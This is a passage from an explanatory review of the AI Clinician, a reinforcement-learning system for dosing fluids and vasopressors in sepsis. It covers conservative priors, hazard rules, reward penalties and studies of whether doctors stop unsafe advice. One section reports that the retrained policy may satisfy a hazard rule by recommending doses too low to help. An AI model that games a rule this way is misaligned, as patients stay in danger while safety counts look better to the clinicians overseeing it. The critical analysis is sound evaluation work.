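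Suppose that survival averages 80% over all states. A rare dose has led five patients to a state with 10% survival, and a common dose has led 500 patients to a state with 30% survival. The model then predicts roughly 74% survival for the rare dose and 35% for the common one. The rare dose has the worse record but the higher prediction, because with only five patients the prediction stays close to the average.

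Valdettaro and Faisal found this in their results. In one state, modelled survival was about 60% under the policy learned from observed frequencies and about 80% under the new policy. They considered the 80% figure likely unreasonable. They had applied the AI Clinician's five-visit rule, but it did not prevent the problem. Choosing the prior that fitted the records best did not prevent it either, because a good overall fit to common transitions is little evidence that the model is accurate for rare doses.

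Under their remedy, a dose can lead only to death or to a state that the records show after that dose. Each of these outcomes gets a prior weight of 1. If five patients all moved to the same living state, the posterior probability of death at that step is 1 in 7. With 500 such patients, it is 1 in 502. A dose therefore needs many good outcomes in the records to offset the prior weight on death.

The effect compounds over a stay. If a patient received a dose with a 1 in 7 risk at each of 18 steps, in a different state each time, modelled survival would be about 6%, even if no recorded patient had died. With the 1 in 502 risk, it would be about 96%.

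However, a rarely used dose can still rank first by luck under this prior. When the only outcomes are survival and death, as in the opening example, the prior is uniform, and the dose that all five patients survived still ranks above the dose that 400 of 500 survived. The rare dose should rank lower in most states, because few patients die within any four-hour step. It can rank higher in states where death is close, which is where a bad recommendation is most dangerous.

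The strength of the penalty also depends on how many different living states the patients moved to, a number with no clear medical meaning. If the five patients moved to five different living states instead of one, the prior weight on living states is larger, and the probability of death falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 11.

Under the conservative model, the new policy raised modelled survival by about 2.1% on average compared with the policy learned from observed frequencies, and by 17.8% in the state with the largest gain. The average counts every state equally, however many patients were in it. More importantly, a gain was to be expected, because the new policy was optimised for the model used to score it, while the older policy was optimised for a different one. The gain is therefore not evidence that more patients would survive, though it does show that the search algorithm works on a problem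 of this size.

Valdettaro and Faisal call the sensitivity to the prior a key limitation and leave the choice of a reliable prior to future work.

### A prior on value

The 2024 algorithm requires a table of states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimistic Value Priors*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) instead placed the prior directly on the value of each action, an approach that also works with continuous measurements and doses. The results on a robot task were preliminary, and training was not yet stable enough. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026) developed the idea further in *Conservative Value Priors*. A conservative value prior is a starting belief that an action is worth little unless the data show otherwise.

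Nobody observes values directly, so the program has to infer them from rewards. Each record gives the reward r for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. If the policy π would then choose π(s′), the values satisfy

r = Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) + noise.

Such an equation links the value of one action to the value of the next. If the chain of records reaches the end of a course of treatment, or returns to an earlier point in the chain, the program can work out every value along it. Valdettaro and colleagues call the actions in such a chain supported. If the chain stops at a state where the records don't contain the policy's next action, the program can infer the differences between values but not the values themselves, and the actions are unsupported.

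An action can therefore appear in the data but still be unsupported. If a common dose leads to a state where the policy would give a dose that nobody received, the long-term value of the first dose is unknown. Methods that only require a policy to stay close to recorded actions would still accept the first dose.

Suppose that one action has been observed once, with a value of 1, another is untried, and the prior counts a tenth as much as one observation. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for the supported action and 0 for the untried one, so the program picks the supported action. With the same data and objective but a prior mean of 2, the posterior means are about 1.09 and 2, so it picks the untried action.

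Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any dataset and policy, there is a prior mean low enough and a prior variance large enough that every supported action has a higher posterior mean than every unsupported action. A large enough prior variance also brings the posterior means of supported actions as close as desired to their true values. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, independent Gaussian priors, and the same result every time an action is taken in a given state.

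The last assumption is a serious obstacle for medicine. If results never vary, one observation of a treatment is enough to know its result, so the proof discards repeated observations. A dose that one patient survived is then as well supported as a dose that 500 survived. With random outcomes, the large prior variance that the theorem requires would make luck a bigger problem, because it gives the prior little weight. If the prior counts as a tenth of a patient with a value of 0, a treatment that five out of five patients survived has a posterior mean of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for one that 400 out of 500 survived.

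The guarantee can also be stricter than a doctor would want. If death is worth 0 and the prior mean is below 0, the program ranks a dose that has always led to death above one that nobody has tried. This rule is sensible for routine care but questionable for a patient who is dying on every known treatment.

For larger problems, the group trains a neural network called a critic to estimate values, and a second network, the actor, to choose actions with high estimated values. The usual loss L_B measures how badly the critic's values fit the equation above. The new method adds one term:

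L = L_B + β · E[ (Q(s, a) − μ)² ].

Here μ is the prior mean, and β sets how strongly the prior pulls the critic's estimates towards μ. The average covers recorded states and the actions that the current policy would choose in them. Where the records contain good evidence about an action, the usual loss dominates and the critic fits the data. Elsewhere, the estimate moves towards μ. The program can choose an action without calculating its uncertainty.

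Valdettaro and colleagues suggest subtracting the smallest observed reward from all rewards, so that no true value should be negative, and then setting μ to 0. They also suggest setting μ to the value of a default policy, such as doing nothing. Doing nothing could be a dangerous baseline in sepsis.

### Tests on a car and simulated robots

The first test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed in a valley to get over a hill. The program learned from four expert trajectories, with a prior mean of 0. The problem was small enough for the group to calculate the posterior exactly instead of training a critic. The learned policy reached the goal from all 15 starting points, while TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against untried actions, failed on the same data. Estimated values were high near the expert trajectories and low elsewhere, even in places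 from which the policy reached the goal.

The exact method uses a length scale to set how far evidence about one state carries over to similar states. The researchers chose it by looking at a plot of the data and making small adjustments after running the experiment. Multiplying it by anything from 0.25 to 5 did not worsen performance. At six times the scale, the program treated distant states as supported by the data, and the car reached the goal from only 13 of the 15 starting points. Choosing the scale from a plot is workable for a car described by its position and velocity, but not for a patient described by 48 variables.

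In a simulated maze, the group recorded moves in all four directions from each of 100 points. Some moves led out of the recorded area to places where the data contained no further moves. The program avoided these moves even though they were in the data, as the definition of support requires.

The larger test used D4RL, a benchmark with recorded movements of simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 15 datasets, the new method averaged 76.9, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL, two widely used offline algorithms. Without the added term, the same base algorithm scored only 9.0. A more complex method, MCQ, did slightly better than the new method, with 79.2.

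Most of the new method's advantage came from datasets generated by random or mediocre policies. On the three expert datasets, it averaged about 105.3 and IQL about 104.8. If hospital records resemble expert data more than random data, its advantage there may be smaller.

The comparison also favors the new method. The researchers tuned β for each task and reported the settings that did best in the true environment, while they took the other algorithms' scores from an earlier paper. The chosen values of β ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. A hospital could not choose β this way, because it would have to try several settings on patients.

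Valdettaro and colleagues suggest using the smallest β that keeps training stable, though they call the evidence for this preliminary. A developer can judge stability without access to the true environment. On the one task they studied in detail, too much regularisation lowered performance gradually, while too little made training unstable. For a medical system, this is a reason to risk setting β too high rather than too low.

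The paper contains no patient data. According to the paper, handling random outcomes in a fully Bayesian way would require a model of the world, which its method is designed to work without. The 2024 algorithm has such a model, but it describes each patient only by one of 752 states.

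## Testing recommendations against known hazards and with clinicians

Uncertainty estimates and conservative priors protect patients from doses with little evidence behind them, but offer little protection from a dangerous dose that doctors have given thousands of times. In the Boston records, doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than 15,000 times, so a method that only counts cases would rate that choice as well supported.

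In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues added knowledge from outside the patient records. They used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that links each hazard of a whole system to a requirement for its machine-learning part. According to the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the York researcher Yan Jia noticed that the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous doses.

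### From hazards to testable rules

The team's intensive care doctors started with extreme underdosing and overdosing of each drug. They turned these hazards into four rules that a computer can check, based on mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP), both in mmHg. CVP is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and doctors use it as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

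| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | Decision points with this condition | Hazardous decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Withheld fluid | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
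| Excess fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The team then compared what the AI Clinician would have recommended at each of these points with what doctors did, and repeated the comparison with other blood pressure thresholds. For three of the four hazards, the AI Clinician recommended hazardous doses less often than doctors chose them. For withheld fluid, the rarest condition, the difference was not statistically significant.

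Next, the team changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the four hazards, while keeping the 2018 points for survival and death. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. They then retrained the program with the new reward and counted again.

Among 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. Some decisions may have matched two hazards, but such a round difference could also be a misprint.)

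### Why a penalty does not forbid a dose

With 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death, a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in survival, ignoring the discount. Suppose that in some state, survival estimated from the records is 75% with a vasopressor and 85% without treatment, because doctors mostly left the healthier patients untreated. The vasopressor then has a value of 50, and no treatment has a value of 70. The penalty lowers the value of no treatment to 40, so the program now recommends the vasopressor. If estimated survival without treatment is 95% instead, the value of no treatment is still 60 after the penalty, and the program recommends leaving the patient untreated.

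The penalty is even smaller when a state includes patients above and below a threshold. If only a third of the untreated patients in a state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty there would be 10 points.

This helps explain how 18,929 hazardous recommendations could remain. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns against encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate them if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Jia had pointed to the lack of a hard rule, and the retrained program still lacked one. A separate check of the patient's actual readings before the screen shows any dose would have brought the count to zero.

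A program can also satisfy a rule without removing the danger. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low pressure. But any vasopressor dose takes a patient with a pressure of 45 out of the "untreated" category, so the count of untreated cases would fall even if the dose was far too low to help.

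### When the doctor had a reason

Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict when doctors would make hazardous decisions. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. They may have tolerated a low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. If so, some hazardous decisions were not mistakes, which makes a hard rule against them more difficult to defend. This possibility matters a lot for the comparison with the AI Clinician, because untreated low pressure makes up about 70% of the doctors' hazardous decisions in the table.

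Other cases look more like errors. Doctors gave excess fluid more often to patients who produced little urine. Giving fluid is a common response to low urine output, but it may harm a patient who already has too much. Festor and colleagues also suggest that some very sick patients stayed on high vasopressor doses through an oversight.

It is often impossible to tell from the records which it was. Doctors deliberately raise blood pressure after some brain haemorrhages. The team also expected that the data still included some patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment. If the team averaged readings within each time step, as in 2018, a doctor who gave a high vasopressor dose and lowered it when the pressure overshot could appear to have given the maximum dose to a patient with high pressure.

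The thresholds are also open to dispute. Doctors disagree about where dangerously low pressure begins, and Festor and colleagues call CVP a poor measure of fluid status, which they used because the data contained nothing better. It would therefore be better for a hard rule to withhold the recommendation and alert the doctor than to substitute another dose. The rule would also need to cover more than the four hazards. The team lists others still to be added, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

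### Scores under different rewards

Off-policy evaluation gave median values of 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained one. Festor and colleagues saw little sign of a trade-off between safety and performance. They acknowledged that the penalties alone would lower the retrained policy's score, but that also makes it impossible to tell from the scores how much the change reduced performance.

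Only the retrained policy's score counts penalties. The 9.5-point drop could therefore mean that roughly one patient in three incurred a single penalty and survival did not change, or that nobody incurred a penalty and almost 5 percentage points more patients died. The team would have had to score both policies on survival alone, and report the hazards separately, to distinguish these explanations.

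The values are implausible as survival forecasts. A value of 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survives, and a value of 0 would mean that half die. In the 2018 data, about 22% of patients died. Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether patients fared worse after hazardous decisions, because off-policy evaluation has known weaknesses. Their evidence that the retrained policy is safer therefore depends on the experts' definitions of danger.

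### Whether doctors stop dangerous advice

The retrained program still recommended a hazardous dose at 1.9% of decision points. Without a hard rule to block these doses, only a doctor could stop them, so the group had reason to ask how well doctors would do this. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and vasopressors for 16 written cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the patient variables that most influenced the recommendation.

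The AI recommendation shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. With an explanation, the average shifts were 85 ml an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice, so these ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to both safe and unsafe AI recommendations, since a shift towards the advice is welcome only if the advice is good. The simulated ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients. The AI recommendation was safe for four of them and an extreme underdose or overdose for the other two.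 The researchers invented all the recommendations, so the experiment did not test the AI Clinician.

The doctors first examined the patient, chose doses for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Then they saw the AI's recommendation, chose doses again, and said whether they would stop the AI from giving its dose automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this also counts doctors who did not stop it and asked for senior help, so it is not comparable with the 29%, which counts only stops. Including those doctors also assumes that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice, and none took part in the study. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so some of these requests may have had little to do with the AI. Still, the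 share of cases in which they asked for help rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that many doctors noticed something was wrong.

Access to a senior colleague seems most important for junior doctors, who asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Two junior doctors also wanted to stop an unsafe recommendation but gave in when the nurse, following a script, pressed them to accept it. The study included only 38 such challenges, too few to estimate how common this would be.

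The explanations did not visibly help. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not fixate more on the explanations or look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often. The doctors probably recognised the unsafe doses because the doses were so far from what they would have prescribed. The group discusses the gaze data further in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024).

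Doctors would find it harder to keep stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations on a real ward, because a third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe and the doctors had no time pressure. If 1.9% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 16 unsafe ones, miss 3, and stop more than 280 safe ones. Doctors who reject about 18 safe recommendations for every unsafe one might soon stop paying attention to the system. Some of the rejected doses could also be the unusual but better treatments that the AI Clinician is meant to find.

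### Showing doctors the uncertainty

None of these experiments tested the screen the group sketched in 2021, which would show doctors a confidence score and the likely variability of the outcome. In the 2023 study, doctors saw a single dose without a range, which Nagendran and colleagues list as a limitation. In the simulation, one explanation described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. This difference is between two estimated values, and it can be large even when one of the estimates is based on five patients.

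A different team, Zhang and co-workers (2024), came closer to the idea with SepsisLab, which predicts how sepsis will develop, shows how uncertain the prediction is and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce that uncertainty. Six clinicians evaluated a prototype, too few to show whether the display improves decisions. The uncertainty it shows is also about the course of the disease, not the effect of a dose.

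A proper test of the 2021 screen would have to include two kinds of bad advice. The first is a rare dose that did well by luck, which should get a low confidence score that could help doctors reject it. The second is leaving low blood pressure untreated, which could get a high score because the records contain so many examples. Doctors who saw that score might accept advice they would otherwise have rejected.

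### Ordinary bad advice in difficult cases

The unsafe doses in the 2025 simulation were deliberately extreme. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used the real output of a different sepsis system, whose mistakes were less obvious. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in the records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With 12 possible treatments, each has about eight cases on average, so the lowest death rate could easily be due to chance.

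Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients favoured the system over doctors overall. The advantage disappeared in the patients doctors presumably most want help with: those with many abnormal readings and those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely.

The team then randomised 228 American critical care doctors to three kinds of advice on difficult written cases: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal.

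Doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommended treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When given options to consider, they chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time. When given options to avoid, they did so 42.9% of the time, which was significantly worse than with a single recommendation.

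Doctors adopted the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, while unaided doctors facing the same choices chose it 8.0% of the time. The increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good, so the 56.3% does not mean that doctors could tell good recommendations from bad ones. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. This seems to have helped, because these nearby treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away. Kahn, Perer and co-workers (2023) had already seen this kind of partial acceptance among 24 intensive care clinicians using an earlier sepsis system.

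The 2025 simulation would have missed much of this, because it mainly tested whether a doctor would stop the advice or let it through. A doctor can let a mediocre recommendation through and prescribe something better, or reject a dangerous one and still shift the prescription towards it. Both studies suggest that extra material on the screen has limited value. One doctor who saw several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Any display of uncertainty could cause the same frustration, since several doses will often have overlapping estimates.

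The list of options to avoid came from the same unreliable mortality estimates as the recommendations, and when the list was poor, doctors sometimes avoided a good treatment because of it. A warning based on hazard rules that experts had agreed on might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

### The hospital studies

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned treatment policy as a ladder with six rungs: a clinically faithful description of the decision, a check of what the records can reveal, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, prospective studies, and monitoring after deployment. Evidence from a higher rung does not replace evidence from a lower one. The AI Clinician's 2018 scores are estimates of value, and the hazard counts are closest to a stress test. The objections about confounding and the order of events concern the second rung, what the records can reveal.

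Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded a validation of the AI Clinician under award AI_AWARD01869, and Imperial College London registered two prospective hospital studies. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the first, which was to run the system in "shadow mode" in two hospital trusts, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. According to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, senior doctors not caring for the patients would choose a dose before and after seeing the AI's, and rate the AI's dose on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study would also record how often the necessary data were missing and how often the system failed.

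The second study was to put the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the investigators had by then used the first study to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety on British patients, but the entry gives no figures. Doctors would say whether they would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if the patient were given the AI's dose automatically. Doctors in the 2025 simulation were asked nearly the same question, so comparing the answers would show whether doctors stop real advice about as often as invented advice.

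No results appear to have been published from either study. The trial-tracking pages for the first (Syfrah, 2022) and the second (Syfrah, 2023) list none and give the status of both as unknown. The first was due to end in August 2024 and the second in June 2023. The AI Clinician is not unusual in lacking such results. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, found that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation.

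Even complete results from the two studies would not have shown whether the AI Clinician saves lives. The first study hid the system's advice from the treating doctors, and the second, with a target of 64 participants, tested whether a large randomised trial was feasible. When the team registered the first study, it estimated that the system could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms. This is much smaller than the fall from about 22% to 8% implied by the 2018 scores, and detecting it would take a large trial.
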